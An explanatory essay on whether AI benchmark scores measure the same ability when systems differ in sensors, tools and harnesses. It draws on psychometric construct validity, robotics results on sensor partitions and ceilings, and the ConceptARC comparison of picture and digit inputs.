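# Do AI capability benchmarks measure the same ability when tools and sensors differ?

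## What would it mean for one benchmark to measure the same ability in two different systems?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. Researchers, companies and regulators use benchmarks to compare artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and they usually assume that a system with a high score on a mathematics benchmark, for example, is good at mathematics. But the systems they compare often work under different conditions. One may receive a picture of the task while another receives a text description, and one may be able to run programs or search the web while another can only write an answer. Their scores may therefore not measure the same ability. Psychologists and school examiners worked on versions of this measurement problem decades before anyone tested a language model.

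Suppose two systems answer the same hundred arithmetic word problems and both get 90 right. One has a code interpreter, which runs code the system writes and returns the result. The other has to do its sums in text. The system with the interpreter chose the right operations on 90 problems and never miscalculated. The system without it chose the right operations on 95 but miscalculated on five of those. The system without the interpreter is therefore five points ahead on the part most people would call mathematical reasoning, even though the total scores are equal.

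A test's construct is the ability its designers want to measure, which nobody can observe directly. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of that construct. The model is the trained network alone. The harness, which many developers call the scaffold, is the software that gives the model its inputs, tools and memory and carries out its actions. A sensor is any channel that brings in information about the task, such as an image, a text encoding or a depth camera. An action tool is anything that can change or query the task environment, such as the interpreter in this case, or a browser or a robot's gripper in others. The sensors, action tools and harness together make up the configuration, and a system is a model together with its configuration. A system's objective is what it is actually trying to achieve, which may differ from what the evaluator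 scores.

The evaluator also has to decide whether the score should describe the model or the whole system. A school buying a homework checker cares about the whole system, including the interpreter that comes with it. A researcher who wants to know what the network learned in training has to subtract the interpreter's contribution somehow. Leaderboards do not always make clear which of the two they describe. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analysed a July 2026 snapshot of the leaderboard run by the testing company Artificial Analysis. Each of the snapshot's 548 rows is a base model at one reasoning or effort setting, so a single network can appear several times with different scores. The company runs every model under one harness, which makes the rows comparable with each other, but each row describes a model as it behaves inside that harness.

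GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school word problems, is a real example of the arithmetic case. Its developers saw that calculation errors could distort a test of reasoning, so they gave their own model a calculator. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) agree with the concern but would have built the fix into the benchmark, because otherwise scores will differ with the testing setup. They suggest letting the system submit a mathematical expression for the scoring software to evaluate, so that no system has to do the calculation itself.

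### Four effects of a change in configuration

A new configuration can make the same ability easier or harder to exercise. Suppose a harness counts a problem as solved if either of two independent attempts is right. A system with a 70% chance of solving a problem in one attempt then has a 91% chance (1 − 0.3²), although the problem calls for the same reasoning as before. Comparing scores from the two rules directly is misleading. An evaluator can in principle convert one into the other, but this requires data on individual problems. A system that always solves the same 70 of 100 problems and never the rest scores 70 under both rules, while a system with a 70% chance on every problem rises from about 70 to about 91. Until someone makes that adjustment, the scores lack measurement invariance, the property that equal ability gives equal expected item scores whatever the configuration.

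Some changes instead remove an obstacle. For example, some harnesses accept answers only in a strict notation such as JSON, a format for structured data, and a model that solves the problem but misplaces a bracket gets no credit. If the evaluator relaxes the format, the score rises even though the model's reasoning hasn't changed. The lower score was a poor measure of the construct, so it makes sense to compare the systems on scores obtained when neither faces the obstacle. Bean and colleagues found structured response formats in 21.1% of the benchmarks they reviewed, and they recommend testing the formatting skill separately and allowing retries.

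Other changes replace one ability with another. To multiply 48,317 by 9,026 in text, a model has to carry digits through a long calculation, whereas with an interpreter it only has to write one line of code. A model could be very good at one and very bad at the other, so one score can't be converted into the other, and two scores of 90% would match only by coincidence. Word problems fall in between, because the interpreter does the calculation but the model still has to choose the operations. Whether the tool has removed an obstacle or replaced the ability depends on which construct the evaluator specified beforehand.

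Finally, a tool can open a shortcut. If the interpreter can read a folder containing the answer key, a correct answer is no longer evidence of mathematical ability, and the evaluator has to block access to the folder or discard the affected problems. The line between a shortcut and replacement is blurry. Suppose a competition problem asks how many whole numbers below 1,000 have some property. A student needs an argument, but a short program can check every number. Running the program is a valid way to get the answer, but it doesn't show whether the system can construct the argument.

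Any of these effects could raise a system's score from 70 to 90 when it gains a tool, so finding out which one occurred requires evidence beyond the score.

### Ability and access

In *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, Messick (1995) uses a term from educational measurement, "construct-irrelevant variance", that covers the problem in both the obstacle and shortcut cases. It means differences in scores that come from something other than the construct, which is what the test is meant to measure. Irrelevant difficulty lowers some scores, as when a history test is so hard to read that poor readers fail questions whose answers they know. Irrelevant easiness raises others, as when some pupils already know the passage in a reading test. Messick adds that the reading demand is relevant if the test is meant to predict success in a job that requires reading. Similarly, the interpreter's help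 is irrelevant when a benchmark is meant to measure the model alone, but relevant when it is meant to measure the whole system.

School testing applies this distinction to skills. A target skill is one the test is meant to measure, and an access skill is one a person needs only to take the test. Lovett (2023), in *Testing Accommodations for Students with Disabilities*, gives the example of a psychometrics exam, where calculating a standard error of measurement is a target skill, while seeing the questions and filling in circles with a pencil are access skills. Help should make up only for missing access skills. A calculator, which Lovett lists among common accommodations, may make up for a missing access skill in a physics exam, but it supplies the answer in an exam on long division. Lovett also treats the comparability of scores with and without help as an empirical question in each case.

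Cognitive scientists draw a related distinction between competence, what a creature or machine knows or can do in principle, and performance, what it does on a particular occasion. The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction, and Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that comparisons between people and machines need it too. Babies drop their toys as if they didn't know that things fall, but when psychologists show them puppet shows, they look longer at an object that floats without support than at one that rests on a surface. They expect unsupported objects to fall, but their poor motor control hides this when they handle toys. Some failures persist after such an obstacle is removed. Chimpanzees lack the vocal tract for English, so researchers raised a chimpanzee named Nim among people and taught him American Sign Language. Nim learned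 some words and short phrases but never the syntax. Because signing doesn't require speech, this failure was much better evidence of a missing ability than a failure to speak English would have been.

Differences in input may also be an obstacle. Firestone points out that human vision is sharp only at the centre of gaze, whereas a machine-vision system may receive a digital file that is equally sharp everywhere. A person and a machine given the same photograph therefore do not start from the same information.

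Millière and Rathkopf (2026), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, apply the distinction to language models. They use "auxiliary oversight" for the mistake of overlooking factors that hold back a model's performance despite its competence. They also warn against dismissing a model's way of solving a problem merely because people solve it differently. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists prompt format, context length and output limits among the factors that can hide an ability. In an example it takes from Kouwenhoven and colleagues, a model that hasn't been trained to follow instructions may be unable to answer in the required format when asked about another person's false belief, but still assign a higher probability to the right completion than to the wrong one.

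Anyone who wants to defend a system can abuse this reasoning by blaming each failure on an obstacle that nobody has found yet, so that no result could count against the claim of competence. Nim's case suggests a reasonable rule, that anyone who blames an obstacle should name it, remove it, and test again. Hidden competence doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know whether a particular system will do a job next week, unless they can change the configuration.

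### The origin of construct validity

The idea of construct validity came out of the work of an American Psychological Association committee, which tried between 1950 and 1954 to specify what test makers should investigate before they publish a test. Some tests can be checked by whether their scores predict a later outcome, such as job performance, but no single outcome shows whether a test measures a trait such as anxiety. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) described what could serve as evidence instead.

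Their answer was that a construct gets its meaning from a network of laws that connect it to observations and to other constructs. Anxiety, for example, should go with sweating under threat and with friends' ratings of tenseness, and a test of anxiety becomes more credible as such predictions come true. The same reasoning applies to very different measurement procedures. Physicists speak of the temperature of the sun and the temperature of a gas in a room, although no one instrument measures both, because a well-supported theory ties both procedures to one quantity. So two configurations could measure the same ability without sharing any sensors or tools. But that claim would need a theory behind it, and nobody has a theory of machine reasoning nearly as good as thermodynamics.

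Cronbach and Meehl also discuss tests that measured something other than their names suggested. If many pupils misread the questions in a mathematics test, a low score may not mean weak mathematical ability. A US Navy aptitude test turned out to draw on both spatial visualization and mathematical reasoning, so two recruits could get the same total with different mixtures of the two abilities, like the two systems with 90 right answers. They write, "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." On that view, even with evidence that GSM8K measures reasoning in models with a calculator, the same inference about models without one needs separate evidence.

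### How far AI benchmarks meet the standard

Bean and colleagues checked how often the makers of language-model benchmarks offer evidence of this kind. Using a keyword search, language-model screening and expert review, they selected 445 articles presenting benchmarks from the proceedings of six leading conferences up to 2024, which 29 experts then coded. Of these articles, 78.2% defined what the benchmark was supposed to measure, but 47.8% of the definitions were contested. Only 53.4% of the articles gave any evidence for construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These percentages are approximate, since two reviewers who coded the same article agreed only moderately (a mean kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), and the sample omits benchmarks that companies published outside these conferences. Still, about half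 of the articles gave no evidence that their scores measure the construct in any configuration, so few can have shown that the scores measure it in two.

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested whether benchmarks measure what their names suggest. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 of capabilities and 39 of safety, and labelled each benchmark with a concept such as reasoning, knowledge or bias. Their analysis used two ideas from psychology: tests of the same concept should rank models similarly (convergent validity), and tests of different concepts should rank them less similarly (discriminant validity). They excluded four benchmarks on which the models barely differed and four with formatting problems, leaving 48.

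The capability benchmarks correlated strongly with one another, and reasoning benchmarks often correlated as strongly with knowledge benchmarks as with other reasoning benchmarks. Desai and colleagues found a similar pattern in individual answers. For each pair of benchmarks, they compared predictions from one shared ability score per model with predictions from a separate score for each benchmark. Separate scores helped no more when one benchmark tested reasoning and the other knowledge than when both tested reasoning. They improved accuracy by 0.011 in the first case and 0.016 in the second, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

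Safety benchmarks had the opposite problem. Tests of refusal, or of bias, correlated weakly and sometimes negatively with one another. This may be partly because "bias" covers several things, but some benchmarks also seem to be mislabeled. In one question from BBQ, a test of social bias, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say who is strong. The passage does not settle it, so a model that answers "John" may be prejudiced or may just reason badly. Accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23).

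These results make correlation a weak tool for deciding whether two configurations measure the same ability. Zhu found an average correlation of 0.79 between pairs of benchmarks on the leaderboard, across subjects as different as scientific knowledge and simulated office work. If nearly all benchmarks correlate with each other, we should expect a high correlation between scores with and without an interpreter even if the interpreter had replaced the ability. Zhu also found that benchmarks of paid professional work formed no statistical factor of their own, although several factors predicted scores on them slightly better than one general index did. The number of abilities an analyst finds in a set of scores therefore depends partly on the test applied.

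How a benchmark collects and scores answers also affected how it ranked models. Among tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, Desai and colleagues estimated how well a shared concept and a shared answer format each predicted that two benchmarks would rank models alike. Format had the larger coefficient, 0.275 against 0.138. All their tasks were single exchanges, so the study has no direct evidence on browsers, interpreters or robots. But three of the models and 14 of the benchmarks also appear in HELM, an earlier large evaluation project, which allows a small comparison of setups. On ten of those benchmarks the two sets of rankings agreed well, with an average correlation of 0.74. On the other four, where models wrote free answers and the scoring software looked for an exact match, the average was 0.25. Desai and colleagues think the likely cause is that HELM put worked examples in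 the prompt and they did not. The 0.25 is a very rough figure, because a rank correlation across three models without ties can take only four values. Still, adding a few worked examples to a prompt is a far smaller change than adding a code interpreter.

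## How does a task written in the evaluator's terms appear to a system with its own sensors and actions?

How much a change of setup matters depends on how it changes the distinctions a system can draw and the actions it can take. An evaluator who writes "push the red block" has in mind a world in which blocks have colours and positions. The goal states are the states of that world in which the red block has moved and the green one has not. But the system may be unable to detect colour. If its only sensor is a thermometer, it can do the task only to the extent that the blocks' temperatures correlate with their colours. Robotics researchers have studied this mismatch in small, fully specified worlds, where they can prove which tasks a given sensor makes possible.

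Zhang and Shell (2020), in *Abstractions for computing all robotic sensors*, describe a task as a network of world states, some of them goals, linked by actions and observations. In their example, a wheeled robot must reach a charging station without falling down a stairwell, and it doesn't know which of three places it is starting from. It can do this with a camera that can pick out a red spot and a grey spot, a sensor that measures the distance to a wall, or a short-range laser scanner. If bumping into walls does no harm, it needs no sensor. Each option requires its own plan. With the distance sensor, for example, the robot drives forward two steps, and a reading of "near" then means that it started from the second place. It never finds out whether it started from the first or the third, but it still reaches a charging station. An evaluator who records only whether the robot arrives would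 give all four versions a perfect score.

### Sensors as partitions

In *Sensor Lattices*, LaValle treats a sensor as a device that partitions the states of the world into groups whose members all produce the same reading. Suppose a table holds a red block and a green block, side by side, and exactly one of them is hot. There are four states, because the red block may be on the left or the right, and so may the hot one. A camera sorts them into two groups by the position of the red block. A thermometer sorts them into two different groups, by the position of the hot block. A system with only one of these sensors cannot tell apart the states in a group, even if the evaluator has different names for them.

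A noisy sensor can give different readings in the same state, so the groups of states that match each reading overlap. *Lattices of sensors reconsidered when less information is preferred* (Zhang and Shell, 2021) therefore uses covers, which are collections of sets that may overlap but together include every state. In its example, a positioning sensor in a world with three positions returns either the true position or a value one off, so a reading of 2 is compatible with all three positions.

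### The distinctions a task requires

Few tasks require a system to tell every state apart. Zhang and Shell describe a robot that can reach its goal from one junction only by turning left, and from another only by turning right. If the junctions look identical to the robot, neither turn is safe at both. The confusion would be harmless if a left turn worked at both. A system can therefore do a task reliably only if it can tell apart the states that require different actions.

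A system doesn't have to tell the situations apart from its first sensor reading. It can act first and use later readings to distinguish them, as the robot with the distance sensor does. Actions can also make the distinction unnecessary. The robot with no sensor succeeds because one fixed sequence of moves leads to a charger from every starting place.

Erdmann (1995), in *Understanding Action and Sensing by Designing Action-Based Sensors*, turned this idea into a method for designing sensors. The designer works backwards from the goal to a plan, assuming perfect sensing but allowing for errors in the robot's movements. The plan gives each state a number that measures how far the robot still has to go. For each action, the designer then marks the region of states where that action lowers the number. An action-based sensor is good enough if it always outputs an action whose region contains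 the current state, even if it doesn't reveal where the robot is.

*Every Action-Based Sensor* (McFassel and Shell, 2020) shows that the method misses some sensors. In the paper's world of seven regions, a robot can reach the goal by a direct route, a Z-shaped route or an S-shaped one. The Z and the S require opposite moves in some regions, so a sensor that indicates the right move for one will indicate the wrong move for the other. Working backwards from the goal yields only the fastest strategy. If the robot instead chooses the Z or the S at random and keeps to it, it always reaches the goal, but no measure of progress fits this plan. One route passes through region d before region e and the other passes through e before d, so each region would have to be closer to the goal than the other. McFassel and Shell prove that only conflicts of this kind can rule out a measure of progress. They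 resolve them by splitting the plan into several plans, each of which leads to its own sensors.

The distinctions a system must draw depend on its strategy as well as the task. To buy something on a website, a system that works from screenshots has to find where the button is, while one that reads the page's source code has to find the button's label. Both may complete the purchase, and the evaluator describes the goal the same way for both.

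### Rankings of sensors

LaValle's lattice arranges all possible sensors by how finely they divide the states. One sensor ranks above another if it makes every distinction the other makes. A camera and a thermometer together rank above either device alone, but neither device ranks above the other. Majumdar, Mei and Pacelli (2022), in *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Robot Control*, point out that most pairs of sensors are incomparable in this way. The ordering assumes that extra information never hurts. Zhang and Shell note that this fails for tasks in which the robot must not learn something, for instance to protect someone's privacy.

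Blackwell's theorem, which the statistician David Blackwell proved in the early 1950s, gives the corresponding result for noisy sensors. Write P(o|s) for the probability that sensor A produces signal o in state s, and Q(o′|s) for the probability that sensor B produces signal o′ in that state. Sensor B is a degraded copy of sensor A if there are probabilities G(o′|o), the same in every state, such that

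Q(o′|s) = Σₒ G(o′|o) P(o|s)

B is a degraded copy of A if someone who sees only A's signal could imitate B by adding noise. For example, a camera that identifies the red block correctly 80% of the time is a degraded copy of one that is right 95% of the time, because randomly flipping one in six of the better camera's answers gives exactly 80% accuracy. The theorem is that A is at least as good as B for every decision problem, whatever the state probabilities and rewards, if and only if B is a degraded copy of A.

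If B is a degraded copy of A, anyone who has A can generate B's signal and follow the best policy for B, so they can do at least as well as someone who has B. Less obviously, if B is not a degraded copy of A, there is always some decision problem in which someone who has B can do better than someone who has A.

This can happen even when both sensors measure the same thing. Suppose a sensitive smoke alarm sounds at every fire but also on half the nights without one, while a strict alarm never sounds without a fire but misses half the fires. Adding random errors to either alarm's output cannot turn it into the other. The sensitive alarm is better where missing a fire would be a disaster, and the strict one where needless evacuations would do serious harm. So anyone who claims that one system has better sensors than another usually has to say for which tasks.

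### The sensor ceiling

For a single task, we can put a number on what a sensor permits. The sensor ceiling is the best expected score that any policy could reach with that sensor, where a policy is a rule for turning readings into actions. If the system receives one signal and takes one action, the ceiling is

Σₒ maxₐ Σₛ P(s) P(o|s) r(s, a)

Here P(s) is the probability of state s, and r(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in that state. For each signal, the formula uses the action with the highest average reward across the states that could have produced the signal, then adds up the results. A bigger network can't beat the ceiling, because it still has to act the same way in states that produce the same signal.

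Suppose the task is "push the red block", with one red and one green block. The red block is on the left in half of the trials. Exactly one block is hot, and in 90% of trials it is the red one. One system has a camera that shows the colours perfectly but makes a mistake in 10% of trials, so it scores 0.9. Another system has only a thermometer and always pushes the hot block, so it also scores 0.9.

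The formula gives the thermometer a ceiling of 0.9. The left block is hot and red in 45% of all trials, and it is hot while the right block is red in 5%. When the left block is hot, the best action is therefore to push left, which contributes 0.45 to the ceiling. The case where the right block is hot contributes another 0.45. The camera's signal always identifies the correct block, so its ceiling is 1.0. A system with no sensor would score 0.5.

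A natural correction is to divide each system's gain over chance by the largest gain available to it. This gives (0.9 − 0.5)/(1.0 − 0.5) = 0.8 for the camera system and (0.9 − 0.5)/(0.9 − 0.5) = 1.0 for the thermometer system. If the evaluator then makes heat independent of colour, so that the red block is hot in only half of the trials, the camera system still scores 0.9, but the thermometer system drops to 0.5.

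| | Camera system | Thermometer system |
|---|---|---|
| Red block hot in 90% of trials: score | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Sensor ceiling | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Share of available gain | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Heat independent of colour: score | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Sensor ceiling | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Share of available gain | 0.8 | undefined (0/0) |

The corrected figures measure how well each system uses the information it gets, which helps an engineer decide whether to improve the policy or buy a better sensor. But the thermometer system's perfect 1.0 measures how well it compares temperatures, while the camera system's 0.8 measures how well it tells colours apart and acts on the difference. Ranking the two by the corrected figure would put a system that can't detect red first in a test of pushing red blocks.

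The correction can fail even when the sensors are identical. Suppose two systems each have a camera and a thermometer. One chooses by colour and makes a mistake in 10% of trials, while the other ignores colour and pushes whatever is hot. Both score 0.9, with a ceiling of 1.0 and a corrected figure of 0.8, but only one will still perform well after the trials change.

The two systems can be told apart by their results on trials where the cues conflict. The original test already includes some, since the green block is hot in 10% of trials. In 100 trials, the system that goes by colour should get about nine of the ten conflicting ones right, and the system that goes by heat will get none. An evaluator who records only the total score loses this evidence.

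A score above the ceiling can also reveal a mistake about the setup. If a system that supposedly had only a thermometer scored 0.97 over thousands of trials, it would have to be getting information about colour from somewhere else.

### A bound from information theory

The exact sum is easy to compute for four states but impractical for a robot with a continuous stream of noisy measurements. Majumdar and colleagues found a way to bound the ceiling without computing it. Their motivating example is the dispute over whether self-driving cars can rely on cameras alone, as Tesla prefers, or need additional sensors, as Waymo believes. Their worked examples are much simpler than driving.

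Their bound for a single decision has two ingredients. One is q, the best expected reward that a system could get while ignoring its sensor, on a scale from 0 to 1. The other is I, the mutual information between the signal and the state, which measures how much a reading reduces uncertainty about the state on average. They prove that the ceiling can't exceed the largest p for which

p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ≤ I

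The left side is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Here it compares a coin that lands heads with probability p to one with probability q. Raising the success rate far above the blind rate requires information, and the sensor supplies a limited amount. If the blind rate is already high, a poor sensor may be enough.

The thermometer example shows that the bound's tightness depends on how we describe the state. If we describe it only by the position of the red block, the thermometer carries about 0.53 bits of information about it, q is 0.5, and the largest p is 0.9, which is exactly the ceiling. If we also include the position of the hot block, the thermometer carries a full bit and the bound rises to 1.0, which is correct but useless. The extra information is about heat, which earns no reward. An evaluator who wants a tight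 bound should include only what affects the score in the description.

In one example from Majumdar and colleagues, a simulated robot faces six cylindrical obstacles in random positions. It has a depth sensor, which measures distances along several rays, and it must pick one of ten paths after a single noisy reading. The score is the probability of getting through without a collision. For a sensor with five rays, they calculated an upper bound of 0.79 on the score of any policy, at 95% confidence. They then trained a neural network to use a sensor with 50 rays, and it scored about 0.86, higher than the bound allows for any policy with the five-ray sensor. If the network had scored below the bound, at 0.75 for example, the comparison would not have shown which sensor was better.

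The bound also applies to tasks with several steps, where it is calculated by working backwards from the last step. In one such task, a robot moves along a row of five cells that contains a goal and a pit of lava. The sequence "left, right, right" brings the robot to the goal from any starting cell. Over five steps, this fixed sequence earns 3.425 points on average, while the bound for a sensor that returns pure noise is 3.5. A robot can therefore get a respectable score on this task without useful information from its sensor. Researchers check for the same possibility in AI benchmarks by removing the image from visual questions.

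The method needs an explicit model of how the sensor behaves in each state. It takes a lot of computation for long tasks because it has to go through every possible sequence of actions. It also leaves out limits on memory and computation, which Majumdar and colleagues list as future work.

### Actions and their visible effects

Systems also differ in what they can do. In *On Comparing the Power of Mobile Robots*, O'Kane and LaValle compare robots by their sensors and actuators together. Actuators are action tools, such as wheels or arms, that move the robot or something else. The histories of two different robots have little in common, so the comparison first translates each history into a shared summary that matters for the task, such as how many times the robot has pushed an object. Robot B dominates robot A if, whenever B starts with a summary at least as good as A's, it can match any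 action of A's with a finite series of its own actions and end with a summary that is still at least as good. In *Dominance and equivalence for sensor-based agents*, O'Kane and LaValle (2007) informally describe this as one agent's ability to "simulate" another. As with sensors, many pairs of robots cannot be ranked.

*Information Requirements of Collision-Based Micromanipulation* (Nilles, Pervan and colleagues, 2020) applies the definition to four designs for a tiny robot that must push a cart along a corridor by bouncing off the walls and into the cart. One design is an imaginary robot that sees everything and can move anywhere at will. The most complex of the three realistic designs has six basic capabilities, including a range sensor and detectors for the two ends of the cart, and it succeeds from any starting position. A design with four of these capabilities succeeds if it starts on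 the left side of the cart, and one with three succeeds only if it starts in the right place and faces the right way.

For this task, the all-seeing robot and the robot with six capabilities are equivalent, since each can simulate the other. Nilles and colleagues add that this wouldn't hold for other tasks, such as moving to a specific point. The definition of equivalence also allows any finite number of steps, so two equivalent robots could get very different scores on a benchmark with a deadline.

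A system's sensors also determine which of its own effects it can detect. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, measure this as empowerment, the most information that an agent's choice of actions can carry to its own sensor. When the outcome of every action is certain, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different sensor readings the agent can produce. On an open grid, an agent that moves for five steps can end up on any of 61 squares, so its empowerment is log₂ 61, or 5.93 bits.

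When the grid contains a box that the agent can push, empowerment remains at 5.93 bits everywhere if the sensor reports only the agent's own position. If the sensor also reports the box's position, empowerment near the box rises to as much as 7.79 bits, or about 221 distinguishable outcomes. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, stress that the agent's actions change the world in the same ways in both cases. The only difference is that the agent can tell the results apart when it senses the box. If the box can't move, sensing it doesn't change empowerment, which lies between 5.86 and 5.93 bits and is lowest near the box because the box blocks some paths.

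If an evaluator asks for the box to end up two squares to the east, an agent that can't see the box is just as able to push it, but can't notice and correct an error. A coding system that can edit a program but can't run it is in a similar position. An agent with low empowerment can still score well, because if it knew where the box started, it could push it to the right square without seeing it. Empowerment also counts every outcome the agent can detect, most of which may be irrelevant to the task.

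### Proposals for a theory of tasks

Each of these results comes from its own small test environment. In *Why Artificial Intelligence Needs a Task Theory*, Thórisson, Bieger and colleagues (2016) argue that AI needs a general way to describe tasks. When aircraft engineers change the wind speed in a simulation, they understand how the change affects the aircraft. AI researchers have no comparable theory of what changes from one test to another.

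In their proposal, a world is a set of variables with rules for how their values change. A body is a list of the variables the controller can read and a list of those it can set. They leave the controller out of the theory to keep the task separate from whoever performs it.

In one example, a vehicle must get past position 10 before time 5 with some energy left. The controller can read only the vehicle's position and set only its power. The evaluator's goal also depends on time and energy, which the controller can't observe, so it can't check whether it is succeeding. It can still succeed by using a constant power of 1.5, which gets the vehicle there in about 4.6 seconds with nearly a third of its energy left. Full power burns all the energy in the first second, and a power of 0.15 takes almost ten seconds.

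*Towards a Theory of Causally Grounded Tasks* (Belenchia, 2021) develops the idea with causal diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects. Some variables are observable, some are manipulable, and some define the goal. The task's designer knows all the variables and the arrows between them, while the agent knows only what it can learn from its observable variables. These observable variables are separate from the things they measure, and other factors can make a reading better or worse during the task. Coarse sensors can merge many variables into a few, as in one of Belenchia's diagrams, where the agent observes seven variables in the world as two. On the view that the body is part of the task, washing dishes by touch is therefore a different task from washing them by sight.

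Irrelevant variables can also make a task harder for the agent without the designer noticing. Belenchia imagines a light that comes on when three switches are in the right positions, which an agent can find in at most eight tries. Adding 997 switches that do nothing doesn't change the solution, but the search becomes much harder for an agent that doesn't know which switches matter.

Thórisson and colleagues hope that such a theory will one day let researchers relate the results of two systems on two different tasks. Neither work achieves this. Belenchia suggests four ways to measure how complicated a task is, but leaves testing them to later research. Even a good measure wouldn't show whether two scores reflect the same ability, because a long multiplication and a route through a maze could be equally complicated.

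### Language models

The results on partitions, degraded copies and ceilings concern the best possible use of a signal, but how well a language model uses a signal also depends on its training. Base64, for example, is a reversible code that rewrites any data as letters, digits and a few symbols. A question in Base64 contains the same information as the question in plain English, so by Blackwell's theorem the two versions are equally good for every decision problem. A model that saw little Base64 in training may still do much worse on the Base64 version.

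Spelling is a similar case. Language models receive text in chunks called tokens, which are often several letters long. The tokens determine the spelling, so the sensor ceiling for counting the letters in a word is 1.0, but a model can reach it only if it has learned which letters each token contains. Two models with the same input can therefore differ in which states they can tell apart in practice, and we can't detect this difference from a description of the sensor alone.

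The same gap affects tools. The text of an arithmetic problem fixes the answer, so the ceiling is 1.0 with or without a code interpreter. The interpreter's output follows from the code the model wrote, so it adds no information in Blackwell's sense. In practice, though, the interpreter can determine whether a model multiplies 48,317 by 9,026 correctly. By contrast, a browser that looks up today's share price can raise the ceiling, because it supplies a fact that the prompt doesn't determine.

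For language models, a more useful ceiling would be the best score among the policies a particular model can carry out. Nobody can calculate this from the sensor, so evaluators can only try different prompts, tools and further training. The best expected score they find is a lower limit on what the model could do. A basic result about robot dominance, that adding a capability never hurts, also depends on an ideal policy that ignores whatever it doesn't need, but a trained model may call a new tool when it would have done better without it.

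Finally, the robot's designer builds the goal into the plan, whereas a language model usually has to read the goal from the same prompt that describes the situation. The model can get every fact about the blocks right and still fail because it misunderstood what "push" meant.

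## What do scores show when a sensor is swapped or removed?

Two sensors that carry the same information have the same sensor ceiling, so a large gap between a model's scores with them must come from how well the model uses each one. The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which François Chollet published in 2019 to test reasoning about unfamiliar problems, allows this comparison. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. A model can receive the grids as pictures or as rows of digits, where each digit from 0 to 9 stands for a colour. Anyone with the colour key can convert either version into the other, so both carry the same information.

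Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) made the comparison in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*. They used ConceptARC, a simpler relative of ARC with 480 puzzles, 30 for each of 16 concepts such as "inside and outside". Three reasoning models had one attempt at each puzzle, with and without being able to run Python code, and an answer counted as correct only if every cell was right. The human results come from an earlier study, in which people saw pictures and drew their answers in an editor.

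| Medium reasoning effort | Digits | Digits, with Python | Picture | Picture, with Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (OpenAI) | 77.1% | 75.6% | 5.6% | 29.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 66.0% | 60.4% | 4.2% | 5.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 60.2% | 55.0% | 5.2% | 6.9% |
| People | – | – | 73.0% | – |

With digits, o3 did slightly better than people. With pictures, which is how people had seen the puzzles, it solved about one in eighteen.

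Some of these differences come from the answer format. The models had to answer in digits even when the puzzle came as a picture, so they had to translate colours into codes. People using an editor did not have to do this. The scoring also rejected correct grids in the wrong layout. When Beger and colleagues accepted those, Claude's score on puzzles given as digits rose from 60.2% to 72.5%, which put it ahead of Gemini. The scores on pictures didn't change, so layout can't explain why they were so low.

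Python helped o3 with pictures because the model used it to run computer-vision software on them, so an action tool was in effect serving as a second sensor. Without Python, o3 scored 6.7% on pictures at low reasoning effort and 5.6% at medium effort, so more reasoning didn't help. Python didn't help with digits, which already give the colour and place of every cell.

### The rules behind the answers

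Beger and colleagues also asked for the rule behind each answer and classified the rules by hand as intended, unintended but fitting all the examples, or wrong.

In one puzzle, the intended rule is to remove the top and bottom objects. Given the grid as digits, Gemini produced a rule that sorts the shapes by size, breaks ties by colour code, and removes the first two. This rule fits the examples only by coincidence, because the codes are arbitrary. Green is 3 and yellow is 4, but nothing in a picture puts green before yellow. Gemini's rule failed on the test grid, but such shortcuts often succeed. In another puzzle, the solver has to return the colour in the middle. Claude's rule was to find the rarest codes, sort them and return the second smallest, which gave the correct answer.

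An accuracy score gives full credit for a correct answer even when the rule given with it is unintended or wrong. With digits and Python, about 27% of the correct answers from o3 and from Gemini came with such a rule, compared with 19% for Claude and 7% for people. The human figure is less certain because nobody could classify the rules behind another 19% of people's correct answers.

With pictures, by contrast, accuracy understated how often the models found the intended rule. o3 stated the rule on 40.0% of the puzzles but solved only 29.2%. Gemini stated it on 23.5% and solved 5.8%, and Claude stated it on 14.4% and solved 6.9%. The models often understood what to do but produced a grid with errors.

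The gap between digits and pictures is smaller when scores count intended rules instead of correct answers. Combining the published percentages gives a rate of about 57% for how often o3 stated the intended rule across all puzzles when it had digits. Its gap is 17 points by this measure, compared with 46 points in accuracy. The gap shrinks from 55 points to 23 for Gemini, but only from 48 to 43 for Claude. With digits, accuracy overstated the competence of o3 and Gemini but not of Claude, which stated the intended rule on about 57% of puzzles and solved 55%.

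These figures assume that a model's stated rule reflects how it reached its answer. The rule matched the grid in more than 90% of cases, which supports that assumption but doesn't prove it. When Beger and colleagues ran 48 of the puzzles three times, the totals barely changed, but a model's rule fell into the same category all three times on only 54–56% of the puzzles. The totals are therefore more reliable than the classification of any one rule. Beger and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people would use the same shortcuts if given digits, so part of the difference between people and models may be due to the input.

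### Newer models

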